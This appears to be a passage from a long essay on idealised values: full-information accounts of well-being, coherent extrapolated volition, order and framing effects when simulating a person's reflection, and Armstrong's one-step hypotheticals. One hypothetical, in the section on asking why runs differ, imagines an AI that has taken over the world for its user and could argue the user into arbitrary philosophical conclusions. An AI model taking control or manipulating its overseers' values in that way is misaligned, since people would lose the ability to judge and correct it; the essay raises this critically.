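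A *full-information account* turns this pattern into a definition: a person's good is what they would want if fully informed. Richard Brandt defended a version in a 1979 book. He proposed testing desires by picturing the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly, and he counted the desires that survived as rational. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, as Shemmer (2011) states it in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it.

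Railton's phrase "want me to want" answers the objection that learning can destroy a desire without showing that it was mistaken. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a LessWrong post, raises this objection and gives the example that nobody who already knew a film would bother to watch it. A commenter replied that the better-informed self has to say what the earlier, slower-thinking self should want. Someone who has just seen a good thriller may not want to see it again but still tell a friend to go.

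This makes the informed self an adviser, and Shemmer argues that this role limits what it can recommend. The adviser can't reasonably want me to have a desire that would be irrational for me, and whether it would be irrational depends on how I could acquire it. So the adviser can recommend only what it could reliably convey to me. If that is right, a simulated person who thinks for a thousand years may learn much that has no bearing on the living person's good.

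### Getting all the information into one head

David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that people can represent the same facts in many ways, and that different representations may move them differently. Denny, for example, was choosing between buying a grand piano and donating to a malaria charity. He still wants the piano after seeing a figure for the expected number of lives saved. A film of one child recovering might make him want to donate, and a film of his own grandchildren around the piano might then make him want the piano again. Everything he has seen is true. More facts won't remove this framing effect, because each new fact also has to be presented in some form.

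Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the whole approach is unworkable. He says it requires the informed self to compare entire lives. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post by the writer Gwern, reconstructs the rest of the argument. If the informed self only reads descriptions of the lives, it may miss things that nobody can learn without living them, so the argument next supposes that it does live them.

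The simulated person might live many lives one after another and remember them all, but then they can't find out what some of those lives are like. For example, a shepherd who has never left his valley doesn't compare it with anywhere else, but someone who remembers five hundred other lives can hardly avoid doing so. The order will also matter, because only the first life is lived without memories of the others.

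Alternatively, the informed self could forget each life before starting the next. It would then experience the shepherd's life accurately, but it would reach a separate verdict in each of several hundred lives, and the shepherd's verdict may conflict with the banker's. Gwern lists possible solutions, including an algorithm to weigh the verdicts and the possibility that a fully informed agent would agree with itself at every stage. But someone would have to choose the algorithm, and the second solution assumes the convergence that is in doubt.

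Simulation makes this arrangement easier to carry out, because copies started from one saved state can live the different lives without anyone having to forget anything. But the copies' verdicts may still conflict, and simulation doesn't reconcile them.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from choices between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business. Each path would make us a different person, who would come to value at least some of what that path offers. She doubts that one mind could take up all these perspectives at once, or that its advice would have authority over us. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, she holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser altered enough to understand every life may have lost that connection.

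Sobel has a related worry, quoted in Murphy (1999), that people value things as they do largely because of limits that full information would remove. For example, a person with one life and too little time has to choose between work and friends, and it is hard to know what someone who could live every life would make of that choice.

Several philosophers have answered parts of this. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati by counting a person's ideals about who to become among their motivations, so a full-information account can include those ideals. Sarch (2010) rejects Rosati's premise that people must be capable of caring about whatever is good for them, and argues that none of her five arguments for it succeeds. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis Gwern summarises, thinks an informed self could compare lives two at a time and rank them accurately,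 though not with perfect precision, much as people rank flavours of ice cream.

Gwern complains that Sobel and Loeb treat human limits as if they applied to any possible mind. Loeb, for instance, objects that it would take lifetimes to learn enough. Gwern's complaint seems fair about time and memory, but it makes Rosati's point about authority harder to answer. As the adviser is enlarged to hold everything, it becomes less obvious why the original person should listen to it.

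Readers of the post also argued over how much Sobel had shown. One gave an example of two lives that are easy to compare: Alice spends her only day of life reading a good book, while Bob spends his being beaten up by angry baboons. Another parodied this argument by noting that a program consisting of the word "halt" will obviously halt, which doesn't refute Turing's proof that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will halt. A third said that "you can't judge lives" sounds like a much bigger claim than "there is some pair of lives you can't compare". The same distinction applies to considered values, since a procedure might give a firm answer about Alice and Bob but none about the hundredth birthday.

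### Why improve the attitudes at all?

In 2005 David Enoch challenged philosophers who think that a person's attitudes make things valuable for them to explain why we should improve those attitudes before consulting them. *Against utilitarianism* quotes his comparison with a watch. We replace a failing watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so the watch may get it wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and nobody would need to replace the battery. Someone who believes that value is independent of our attitudes can say that informed people are likelier to perceive it, but the philosophers Enoch challenged can't.

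The opening examples in Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) suggest what they might say instead. In one, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Getting what she wants would not benefit her, but we can explain this without supposing that marriages have a value apart from anyone's attitudes. The marriage she wants is different from the one she would get, and correcting her beliefs would show what she thinks of the one she would get.

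That seems enough to justify correcting someone's facts, but it less clearly justifies adding empathy, calm or centuries of debate. *On the limits of idealized values* lists eight people whose present attitudes seem mistaken, and only one, Alfred, is plainly wrong about a fact. He wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot built by aliens. The other seven, including Denny with his piano, need more than a factual correction, and Carlsmith suspects that the idea of idealisation gets much of its appeal from cases like Alfred's.

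### Choosing the procedure

Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, a robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" in a slot reserved for its goal. One can find out what Clippy values by reading the slot, and can make Clippy smarter while checking that it still wants paperclips. People have no such slot, so an idealisation procedure can't hold their values fixed while it improves the rest of them. The procedure is supposed to produce their values. But a bang on the head might also give a muddled person consistent goals, so there has to be some reason to prefer the procedure.

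The facts alone don't seem to determine one answer. Full information is the best candidate for settling it, because a person who has it isn't missing any facts. Carlsmith replies that if a person can't learn from ordinary knowledge what to want for its own sake, they can't learn it from perfect knowledge either. They would still have to settle the conflicts between their intuitions. Designers who add further conditions face the same difficulty. They have to explain why the person should decide when calm rather than when emotional, and what counts as a bias if there is no independent truth for it to lead away from.

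Nick Beckstead suggested to Carlsmith that people could use whatever standards of reasoning work in subjects that do have right answers. If simplicity is a good guide in physics, for example, it would also count in ethics. Carlsmith doesn't see why it should. Physicists can trust simplicity because, we can assume, the truth about nature is often simple. But on the view he is examining, there is no truth about value until the procedure has finished.

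A designer could instead ask which procedure the person favours. Coherent extrapolated volition does something like this when it extrapolates people towards who they wish to be. But people are in conflict about procedures too, and telling them to use their preferred one assumes they have already settled that conflict. This approach also gives desires about other desires an authority that Carlsmith thinks needs defending. Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer, and wishes that she didn't. Both are desires, so why should the wish win just because it is about the other one? Most readers will side with Harriet's wish, but perhaps because cruelty is bad and not because meta-preferences outrank preferences. If she felt a spontaneous kindness and wished she were harder, giving priority to her wish would look much less attractive.

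Another problem is that if a person's present preference fixes the procedure, the person can't be wrong about which procedure to use. Some people would choose one that locks in their beliefs early, and would never discover that the beliefs were false. Others would learn that a procedure will make them give up something they cherish, and would sensibly doubt the procedure for that reason, but this approach doesn't allow for such doubt.

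Idealising such people might help them choose better, but someone would first have to choose the procedure for idealising them, which leads to a regress. One can stop the regress by requiring only that anyone who has been through a procedure would choose it again. Carlsmith objects that this test is too easy to pass. Someone brainwashed into wanting as many paperclips as possible would approve of the brainwashing, because it led to more paperclips. In Armstrong's example, Long's convert and Kurtz's convert would presumably each recommend meeting their own persuader first.

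Christiano, replying under the essay, agreed that idealisation doesn't work as a definition of what is good but defended it as a rule of thumb. He would take small steps, with the person at each step approving the next. The early steps might only remove the risk of extinction or some destructive conflict, which would leave people better placed to decide how to continue. This improves on self-approval because people approve each change before it happens, and few would consent in advance to being brainwashed. Christiano conceded that even the simplest steps involve value judgements, since different steps could shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires. Two series of small steps could therefore gradually diverge, even if the person consented to every step in both.

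### Insight or manipulation

The egoist novel shows the trouble with approval after the event especially clearly. Carlsmith's altruist can regard the novel as brainwashing before reading it, but will afterwards regard it as a view of a more compelling way to live. In a second case, which Carlsmith credits to Carl Shulman, people who spend time in a machine that produces bliss come out believing that time in the machine is the highest good. Their brains have received strong reward signals of the same kind that travel, food and love produce. Someone who predicts that this would happen to them has to decide whether they would be acquiring an addiction or learning how good the experience is.

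When an orator convinces his audience that two plus two is five, we can tell from arithmetic that something has gone wrong. We have no such independent check for values if the procedure is what makes them correct. Shulman's test is to distrust any method that would persuade people whatever its message. This rules out the hypnotic orator, but not a message that takes people over because of its content. Carlsmith worries that there may be many such messages, and that someone trying to acquire full information would eventually encounter them.

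The economist Robin Hanson offers a different reason for suspicion in *Fear of persuasion*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting with the philosopher Agnes Callard. He says listeners fear that a speaker has selected persuasive arguments to suit an agenda and left out the replies. An advantage of this explanation is that someone running a simulation could address the problem by supplying what the speaker omitted. By this standard, a meeting with Long would be suspect if nobody mentioned Kurtz's case. The standard is less helpful for judging the novel, because all novelists choose what to include, even those whose books make their readers kinder.

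None of these tests settles every case, and perhaps no test could without taking a side on the values in dispute. A designer can still combine them to exclude the worst influences, but in less clear cases two reasonable designers would admit different books.

### Mood and breakfast

In 2008 a LessWrong reader called Marcello objected to Yudkowsky's account of extrapolation, arguing that someone's mood when they heard an argument could influence which arguments they came to trust. This could happen even if nobody was trying to manipulate them. For example, a tired simulated person might find Professor Long pompous and discount his appeal to the distant future, then judge a different argument the next week partly by how it fits with what they decided about Long. Over many such steps, the initially small effect of tiredness could come to matter more than anything Long said.

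Carlsmith extends the idea to the choice of procedure. Suppose Bob plans to settle his values through a "moral parliament", in which delegates argue for his various moral views. The rules he writes for it might depend on the weather, what he ate for breakfast or the order in which he read certain books. If he is then asked on which occasion his rules best represented how he really wants to decide, his answer might also change from day to day.

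A simulated person's mood is part of the saved state. A program with no random element will produce the same verdict every time it receives the same inputs, which could look like stability. To expose the dependence Marcello described, the designers would have to vary the mood as well as the speaker, for example by starting from brain scans taken on several days.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI should act where people's extrapolated wishes cohere and refrain where they don't. That works when inaction is harmless, but in the hundredth birthday example it isn't clear what refraining would mean. At ninety-nine, the person will ask for another year, and an AI that controls the treatment must either give it or withhold it.

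Another reader went further and accepted that the outcome might be chaotic. He pictured a thousand copies of Christiano living together in comfort and debating what the AI should do until a large supermajority agreed on a plan. Slightly different versions of this group might settle on quite different plans. He would still be pretty happy to let a randomly chosen version decide the future, because having many possible answers doesn't make every answer as good as any other. This is a strong reply to people who fear catastrophe, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to know what they themselves value.

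### Grounds for expecting agreement

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that having a reason to do something means that one's fully rational self would want it done, and that all fully rational people would want the same things done in a given situation. He took some encouragement from past moral disputes that argument had settled. Sobel argued against such convergence in a separate 1999 paper. Many moral realists, who hold that moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes, have a different reason to expect agreement: two surveyors who start from opposite sides of a mountain should agree on its height. But realism alone doesn't guarantee that people's values would converge, since some realists think a person could reason flawlessly and still never care about what is truly good.

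Smith's thesis that all rational people would agree is stronger than a simulation of one person needs. If it is true, a person will reach the same answer whichever philosopher they hear first. But to find each person's considered values, it would be enough for that person to reach the same answer in every run, even if two people always disagreed with each other.

In Yudkowsky's *The Meaning of Right* (2008), the hope for agreement rests on shared human psychology. For example, if three people find a pie and argue about how to divide it, equal shares are bound to occur to all of them. He thought human values might become much more alike if everyone knew all the facts and had a million years to think, though he added that they might not. He did not expect any argument to persuade every possible mind, least of all one that wanted only paperclips.

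The pie is an easy case for agreement because nothing distinguishes the three people. If one of them baked it and another hasn't eaten since yesterday, equal shares are no longer the obvious answer. In a comment on the post, a reader imagined two fully rational, well-informed people: Bob, who ends up wanting to satisfy as many preferences as possible, and Sally, who ends up following rules that any rational agent could will everyone to follow. The reader thought it plausible that they would never agree. Another reader suggested that agreement might come about because someone who knew every living person's story as well as they know their friends' would come to care about all of them, which may be why appeals to help a single child work better than appeals to help a huge number. Caring about everyone could make people more generous and still leave them unsure how to weigh a friend's next year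 against a friend's lifelong plan.

Carlsmith allows that partial agreement would be worth having. Few of his possible selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do so even if those selves disagree about much else. People who can't agree on a voting procedure can still unanimously reject one under which everybody loses horribly. A vague concept can also still be useful, since some people are definitely bald even though nobody can specify the number of hairs. One of Gwern's readers applied this to Sobel's argument. If some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for that person, and a good theory should reflect that.

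How much that helps depends on the design. Yudkowsky's AI can leave a question pending, but the AI in Christiano's 2012 scheme maximises a number, so it needs one even when a question is unsettled.

In the discussion below his essay, Carlsmith called the amount of convergence an empirical question and guessed that a fair number of individuals would be sensitive to where their reflection began. He also mentioned that every route to full information might include some idea that people can't let go of once they encounter it. All the simulated runs would then agree and be wrong, which should worry anyone who relies on agreement as evidence. However, a theory that defines value by the outcome may leave no sense in which they could be wrong.

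### Long procedures and short ones

Some of these objections apply to an afternoon's thought as much as to a thousand years of it. Any procedure has to phrase its question in some way and put it to someone in some mood. It also needs a rule for weighing one conviction against another, which the person may not already have. This is true of QACI, which allows a single day, and of asking a living person to sleep on a question. A short procedure's approval of itself is also no better as evidence than a long one's.

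Sobel's and Rosati's arguments about holding many lives in one mind depend on how much the person must take in. Murphy observed that a theory that requires less information might avoid them. Leike's simulated citizens need a briefing about a chatbot's answer but don't need to know what every possible life is like, so the problem hardly arises for them.

The centuries of reflection in Christiano's 2012 scheme raise a serious problem, because the self that emerges may be too different from the original person to be a guide to that person's values. Carlsmith imagines consulting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This self's ideal world is made of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, computing something for which humans have no concept. It is "kind of like happiness", though probably not conscious. The larger self warns the ordinary Carlsmith that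 creating a field of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether he is hearing from a wiser self or from an alien that happens to have started out as him. He also asks whether the owner of a sick dog should be guided by what the dog would want if it had a brain that size.

Simulating a person alone raises a different difficulty. A commenter on the essay said people use morality partly to cooperate, partly to attack rivals and partly to compete for status, and asked whether an idealised self should live somewhere that morality still has these uses. The 2012 scheme leaves that to the simulated person, who begins alone and may create whatever company they like. Yudkowsky's extrapolated people grow up together, so morality keeps all three uses.

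One reader of a later discussion compared extrapolation to going downhill in a valley that looks smooth from a distance. A moderate amount of extra intelligence and time would take a person in a fairly consistent direction, but unlimited amounts might leave different runs of the simulation in different small hollows on the valley floor. He would therefore stop while the direction was still clear. The idea that human values have this shape is a guess, but designers could test it by lengthening a simulated person's reflection in stages and checking when the runs begin to diverge.

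Carlsmith concludes that even perfect agreement would leave the person a choice. When a friend was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith replied that the friend could refuse to follow that self. A person who reads the result of a simulation can also refuse to follow it, but an AI built to act on the result can't refuse for them unless its designers have included something like Yudkowsky's Last Judge, which has the power to veto the result.

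## Trying many orders and asking the person to judge the results

A simulated person can hear the same arguments in every possible order, starting fresh each time. Yudkowsky raised the problem of order in 2008, in a reply to a commenter called Paul. As Yudkowsky understood him, Paul wanted to ask what someone would decide if they could search a larger space of arguments. Yudkowsky answered that different orderings might convince people of different things, and that coherent extrapolated volition would have to handle this somehow. He suggested weighting the possibilities (by length, for instance), combining them, and acting only where they strongly agree. He left the details open, though the result depends a good deal on them.

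### Three arguments, six orders

The person in *Humans are not agents* does not want to live past a hundred but will always want another year. Call Professor Long's case for long-term wishes L, and Paul Kurtz's case for short-term wishes S. Add a third argument, M, the advice to hear both sides before deciding. Suppose, as Armstrong did, that the first argument the person hears determines their conclusion. Suppose also that someone who hears M first listens to both sides and ends up agreeing with L.

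Three arguments can come in six orders. The person ends up favouring long-term wishes in the four that start with L or M, and short-term wishes in the two that start with S. Trying all six orders is already better than a single run, and it means whoever drew up the schedule no longer decides the result.

The number of orders grows quickly, however. Ten arguments have 3,628,800 orders, and if each run lasts one simulated day, the full set takes nearly ten thousand years of simulated time. Fortunately the designers can draw 1,000 orders at random and record the share that end in L. The usual 95% margin of error on that share is at most

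$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{1000}}\approx 0.031,$$

or about three percentage points. The margin depends on the number of runs and not on the number of arguments, so a thousand runs would do just as well for twenty arguments, which have over two quintillion orders.

A sample of this size can still miss rare outcomes. If one order in 10,000 turns the person into a fanatic, there is about a 90% chance that none of the thousand runs will use one. The sample is good enough to estimate roughly how divided a person is, but it can't establish that every order leads to the same result.

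### What counts as one argument

Suppose three writers have each published a version of Kurtz's case, with the same reasoning in slightly different words, and the designers put all three in the pool. The five arguments now in the pool have 120 possible orders, and a version of S comes first in 72 of them. S therefore wins three-fifths of the time, and the majority has switched sides although nobody has offered a new reason. With $k$ versions of S in the pool, S wins in $k/(k+2)$ of the orders. Running more orders won't correct this, because three-fifths is already the exact share across all 120.

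A pool of arguments collected from libraries and the internet would contain many near-duplicates of popular arguments, so the average would partly measure popularity.

The obvious remedy is to group similar arguments and count each group once. Armstrong does something like this in *Full toy model for preference learning*, where he works out an agent's preferences about where to put two kinds of object. He collects similar comparisons together, including different phrasings of the same question, before combining them. That works well when two items differ only in wording, but arguments can resemble each other in more than one way. The same five arguments give three different results:

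| How the designers count | Share ending in L | Share ending in S |
|---|---|---|
| Every version separately | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| The three versions of S as one argument | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| One group for each conclusion, so that M joins L | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The middle row looks most natural, since M gives no reason to prefer long-term wishes and only happens to lead to them. But a designer might decide that M doesn't belong in the pool, because it is advice about how to decide. Anyone who accepts M will think that only the orders beginning with it were run properly, and L wins in all of those. However, a person who meets S first never accepts M, so the designer would have to accept it on the person's behalf.

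Yudkowsky's suggestion of weighting by length has similar problems. Every complete order of the same arguments has the same total length, so length can make a difference only if the weighting applies to single arguments. Suppose L takes three pages, M two and S one, and the designers make an argument twice as likely to come first for every page it is shorter. S then comes first four times in seven and wins a majority without any duplicates. If somebody pads S out to four pages, it comes first only one time in seven.

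In the same reply, Yudkowsky told Paul that anyone whose theory relies on "reasons" has to explain how to compute a reason. Counting the possible orders of arguments raises a practical version of this problem, because we have to decide where one argument ends and the next begins before we can average over arguments.

The difficulty also arises outside philosophical arguments. Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines asking someone, at various times and in various words, what they would pay for a small violin. The answers vary widely, with a mean of around 5.5 (he doesn't give a currency). The price varies with the time of day and with whether the questioner truthfully calls the violin "handmade". There are fewer answers from the evening than from other times, and correcting for that raises the average a little. One could also ask whether the morning, midday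 or evening self represents the person best, or whether their liking for handmade things is genuine or just a passing warm feeling. Armstrong thinks the person's meta-preferences are highly relevant to these choices, which is a reason to consult the person again.

### Putting the tally to the person

The forum reader who first suggested showing a simulated person how their answer depends on the philosopher hoped this would prompt a new and better judgement. In the example with L, S and M, the designers first have to choose which copy of the simulated person to show. Copies that have already met Long or Kurtz are no use, because nothing they hear later can change their minds, so the designers need a fresh copy that has heard nobody. But then the tally is the first thing that copy hears, and whoever presents it takes over the role of the first philosopher.

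The presenter can influence the verdict even while being honest. The tally sounds like a finding if the presenter says "Two-thirds of the orders ended with you putting your long-term wishes first," but like an accident if the presenter says "The first argument you heard settled it every time." Both statements are true. The presenter also has to decide whether to mention that two more copies of Kurtz's argument would have reversed the majority.

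The designers can vary the presentation as they varied the order. They write a dozen presentations with different speakers and wording, and show each one to a fresh copy. If all the copies give the same verdict, the designers can stop, even if that verdict is for neither L nor S. For example, the copies might all prefer to put off the decision until they are ninety-nine, which would be a stable answer from someone whose opinions on the original question were unstable. If the copies disagree, the designers have a second tally, which someone also has to present.

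Philosophers who study moral uncertainty know this regress well. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right needs a rule for acting under that uncertainty, but may also be unsure which rule is right, and so on. One response is that at least one rule must bind people whatever they believe about it. Another is that the regress is harmless in some cases where people can put a number on how worthwhile each option is.

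A simple example shows how the numbers can help. Suppose one rule scores another year of life at 40, another scores it at 80, and the person wavers between two ways of mixing them. One mixture gives three-quarters of the weight to the lower score and the other gives it a quarter, so the mixed scores are 50 and 70. If the person then wavers between the same two weightings for mixing these new scores, the results are 55 and 65. Each further level halves the gap, and the scores approach 60.

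Armstrong's person doesn't give scores, only a yes to Long or a yes to Kurtz. Verdicts like these can also settle down, but sometimes for a bad reason. Suppose each fresh copy hears three verdicts, drawn at random from the level below, and sides with the majority of the three. If a share $p$ of the verdicts at one level favour L, the share at the next level is

$$p' = 3p^2-2p^3.$$

Starting from two-thirds, the share rises to 74%, then 83%, and passes 99% at the fifth step. Starting from two-fifths, as it would with three versions of S in the pool, it falls to 35%, then 28%, and reaches 3% at the fifth. The copies become nearly unanimous in both cases, but in opposite directions, only because somebody counted Kurtz's argument differently. So agreement at a higher level can't show that the designers chose the pool well.

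In other cases the verdicts never settle. If the person always sides with the latest presenter, the verdicts at each level will be as divided as the presentations. Or the person may dislike being told what they think. Armstrong expects that people who are told their true preferences by an AI will insist that their real ones are subtly different. Someone stubborn enough would choose S on hearing that most copies chose L, then L on hearing that most chose S, and could keep switching forever.

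One reader of Armstrong's post claimed that people have only a couple of levels of articulated meta-preferences. If so, a person asked for a verdict at the fourth level would make it up on the spot. It seems sensible to try only two or three levels and, if the presentation still affects the verdict, to record the question as unsettled.

### Asking why the runs differ

A tally doesn't show why the copies disagreed. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo says the classic idea from Yudkowsky, Christiano and others is to ask the AI to predict what you would conclude if you were a bit smarter and had more time to think. If your conclusions would depend on the starting conditions, the AI should explain what you would conclude under different conditions and why.

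Sometimes an explanation would resolve the disagreement. The AI might report that the copies persuaded by Kurtz all assumed they would be healthy at a hundred and ten. The designers could then correct that belief and run the orders again. Or the AI might report that the copies who dismissed Long were tired. The designers could easily test that explanation, rather than trust it, by starting every copy rested and checking whether the disagreement shrinks.

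Suppose instead that the AI reports that S won because it describes one more spring very vividly, while L is abstract. The designers could rewrite S in duller prose and confirm that the vividness made the difference. But they still wouldn't know whether the vividness had distorted the person's judgement or helped the person grasp what another year would be like.

Kokotajlo also gives an example in which the AI itself is the problem. An AI that follows your intentions has taken over the world on your behalf and is waiting for orders. You strongly suspect that it could convince you of several different answers to many philosophical questions, even if it said only things it believed. When you once asked about its ethical views, it said that only minimising suffering matters. You questioned it further and found that by "suffering" it meant roughly the error score that its own training had reduced,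 and that it based its view on intuition and a preference for simplicity. You don't share the intuition, but you stop asking questions because you are afraid it will persuade you.

Someone in that position would be right to distrust the AI's account of why their simulated selves disagree. They could still test its causal claims by rerunning the simulations. For claims they can't test this way, they could ask an advocate of each side to explain the disagreement separately, but they would then have to decide which advocate to hear first.

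### Simulating whole civilisations

Kokotajlo's example was a reply to Wei Dai in a LessWrong discussion that ran into 2026. Dai is a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and his writing on decision theory and AI safety. He had imagined a person or civilisation with a lot of computing power but little philosophical ability. Their AI is no better at philosophy, or they can't trust it not to argue them into arbitrary conclusions. Dai asked how they could use some of that computing power to make philosophical progress. He suggested simulating a range of civilisations, diverse enough that they don't all fall into the same trap, and looking at the distribution of their arguments and conclusions.

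An unnamed commenter replied that this civilisation would need an odd combination of strengths and weaknesses. It would have to be bad at philosophy but reflective enough to know it, capable enough to secure enormous computing power, and coordinated enough that nobody used that power to build an AI that took charge. Dai answered that competent civilisations might also want the simulations as an additional check, since thousands or even millions of them would use very little compared with the universe's worth of resources that a philosophical mistake could waste. The commenter wondered why Dai thought there was so much room for improvement in philosophical competence that even much wiser civilisations would distrust their own.

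Kokotajlo had a different objection. He understood Dai to want the AI to search the simulated civilisations for reasoning that might appeal to the user, and to present it all in a list. He asked why a user who trusts the AI to pick out such reasoning wouldn't also trust it to do the reasoning. He suggested that the user could tell the AI to do ten thousand years of philosophy, using only styles of argument the user would recognise as valid, and then report its conclusions.

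Dai said he would put the whole unfiltered set of outcomes in a secure database, rather than a list, and let fairly simple, secure programs collect statistics from it, because reading the arguments directly might be dangerous. He would want to know what percentage of civilisations believe they have solved ethics, how many clusters of solutions there are, and whether particular features of a civilisation go with particular conclusions. The statistics might suggest which clusters were safer or more promising to examine. He also doubted that he was a good starting point for extrapolation, since he might be too corrupted or biased, and thought the same could be true of many people and whole societies.

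This answers Kokotajlo fairly well. Ten thousand years of reasoning in styles you already accept would keep any flaws in those styles, whereas simulated civilisations might not share your mistakes. The correlations could also be useful in ways a plain count is not. If nearly every long-lived species sided with Kurtz and nearly every short-lived one with Long, a person thinking about their hundredth birthday would learn something about where their own opinion probably came from.

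But the person wanted to know about themselves, and the statistics describe civilisations. Even if 70% of civilisations put long-term wishes first, this person might agree with the other 30%. The designers also have to choose which civilisations to simulate, and a thousand slight variations on ancient Rome would distort the distribution just as three versions of S did. Dai would treat the results as clues rather than votes, which reduces the problem, but a designer who investigates the largest cluster first still relies on the count.

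A smaller version uses AIs in place of civilisations. On the podcast of the research group Forethought, the philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein discusses training AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or principles for forming beliefs, and looking for convergence among them. The host, Fin Moorhouse, doubts that having AIs evaluate themselves repeatedly would work as well as it needs to. They also discuss the risk that developers lock in something mediocre by selecting against moral conclusions that seem weird to humans. A designer who examined only the familiar-looking clusters in Dai's database would run the same risk.

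### One short question at a time

All these methods let the person hear several arguments in sequence before giving a verdict. Armstrong proposed keeping the process so short that there is hardly any sequence. In *One step hypotheticals* he considers brief interventions, such as a question from a friend, an email, or something striking on a background television. Each leads the person to imagine a situation and judge it better or worse than another. The person doesn't have to answer aloud.

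Each intervention has to be the first in a short period, say a week. The AI therefore imagines many separate versions of that week, each with one intervention, and estimates how the person would react in each. Nobody carries out the interventions. This method is meant to record reactions as close as possible to the person's initial ones, and to give the AI little power to change the person's values while learning them.

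The questions can still be new to the person. For example, Armstrong would ask whether Neanderthals should have human rights if somebody discovered a living tribe today. He calls this "a minimum extrapolation, the very first tentative step" of coherent extrapolated volition. The aim is to find out what people would think when they first meet an unfamiliar problem, not what they would think if they were smarter.

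This removes order effects between arguments, because no question has another before it, but framing effects remain. The person in the birthday example says no when asked whether they want to live past a hundred, but may well say yes when asked whether they would like another year once they reach ninety-nine, though both questions are short and fair. A reader called Avturchin asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice that could easily have gone the other way. Armstrong thought it was a bit of both. He expected the answers to contradict one another more than answers to everyday questions do, depending on phrasing and timing. But he did not expect them to be random, and he thought the pattern of contradictions would also be informative.

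M is harder to fit in, because a person can't react properly to the advice to listen to both sides without doing so, and that takes more than one step. *Simple and composite partial preferences* covers cases where a question sets off a chain of reasoning. Armstrong treats the result as a collection of small preferences tied together by a way of reasoning, which is itself a kind of meta-preference. Breaking down the person's reasoning this way may be informative, but it doesn't show what they would have concluded after hearing out Long and Kurtz.

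Meta-preferences with conditions attached cause a similar problem. *Conditional meta-preferences* gives the example of someone who wants to keep believing a claim even against strong evidence, but would want to drop it if most of their social group did. This person's answer will depend on whether the question says that the group has dropped the claim. Armstrong would accept such preferences only if a short piece of information, unlikely to manipulate the person, is enough to meet the condition. He would also give them more weight if they fit a consistent story of who the person is or wants to be.

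A short intervention can still change a person a lot. Armstrong himself gives the example of a pleasant ten-minute conversation that amounts to brainwashing. The limit has to be on how much a question changes the person, and someone has to measure that.

Getting the answers from a living person is also hard. In the violin example, an agent without a good model of the person's brain could ask only one or perhaps two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed and tainted further answers. Armstrong suggests that the agent could watch how the person values other things at different hours and under different descriptions, learn general patterns, and use them to correct the single answer it has. A commenter asked why the later answers should be the tainted ones, since we usually trust an opinion more when someone has thought about it longer. This is a fair challenge to the whole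 approach, because although first reactions are useful for limiting an AI's influence, many people would say their second thoughts are closer to what they value.

Armstrong would not wait for the person's second thoughts to settle. In an interview about his research agenda, Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he says that it is very easy to reach reflective equilibrium by having very simple preferences, or none in particular, so pushing people towards it risks losing preferences they care about. He would rather build a messy combination that keeps as much as possible. By default, he takes a weighted sum of preferences about the world. He combines preferences about what sort of person to be more gently, because he considers them more fragile and wants none of them to lose too much. The person's meta-preferences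 can override these defaults.

Adding the weighted wishes would at least produce an answer for the hundredth birthday. That answer would depend on how strongly the person reacted to each question and on how many versions of each question the designers included, so they would have to group near-duplicates here too.

### Acting only where the runs agree

In his 2008 reply, Yudkowsky also said to act only where there is strong coherence. With the original pool, L wins two-thirds of the orders, which few people would call strong. An AI with a 90% threshold would leave the question open. It would do the same with three versions of S in the pool, so this rule is much less sensitive to duplicates than a majority vote. Enough duplicates could still decide the result, since eighteen versions of S would give S 90% of the orders.

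In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky wanted coherence to depend on how strong and clear preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He was writing about disagreement between people, but one could treat the runs of a single person the same way. If the copies who chose L only slightly preferred it and those who chose S were adamant, the tally of four to two would overstate the case for L. The designers would then need a way to measure conviction, which a persuasive speaker can also raise.

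Armstrong supports a similar caution for a different reason. He thinks contradictions are fairly easy to deal with, and the hard cases are those where people have no preference yet. His example is a country that elects someone dubious who starts to behave like an autocrat. People have one category for tyranny, which they should resist, and another for democratic setbacks, which they should wait out and vote against. The new situation has features of both, so they can put it in either. He concludes that we shouldn't go too far into exotic futures where our moral categories break down, because a large loss seems more likely there than a large gain. A forum commenter wanted to apply this to the AI's whole task, arguing that if the AI gives people good, mostly normal surroundings, most of their preferences will work as they are, without much extrapolation.

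Agreement between orders can also be misleading. If the designers leave S out of the pool, every order ends in L and the verdict looks robust. Armstrong thinks agreement can be suspicious even when nobody has tampered with the pool. If many people with very different preferences end up in similar places, he says, the process is probably discarding much of what they started with. This applies more to agreement between people than to agreement between runs of one person, but a procedure that discarded much of a person's preferences would also make their runs agree.

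If a question is left open, ordinary people go on deciding it using their present judgement. One commenter defended this as reasonable, since any extrapolation has to improve on that judgement. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Wei Dai, discusses the related question of whether a good future requires philosophical convergence or whether well-designed institutions would be enough.

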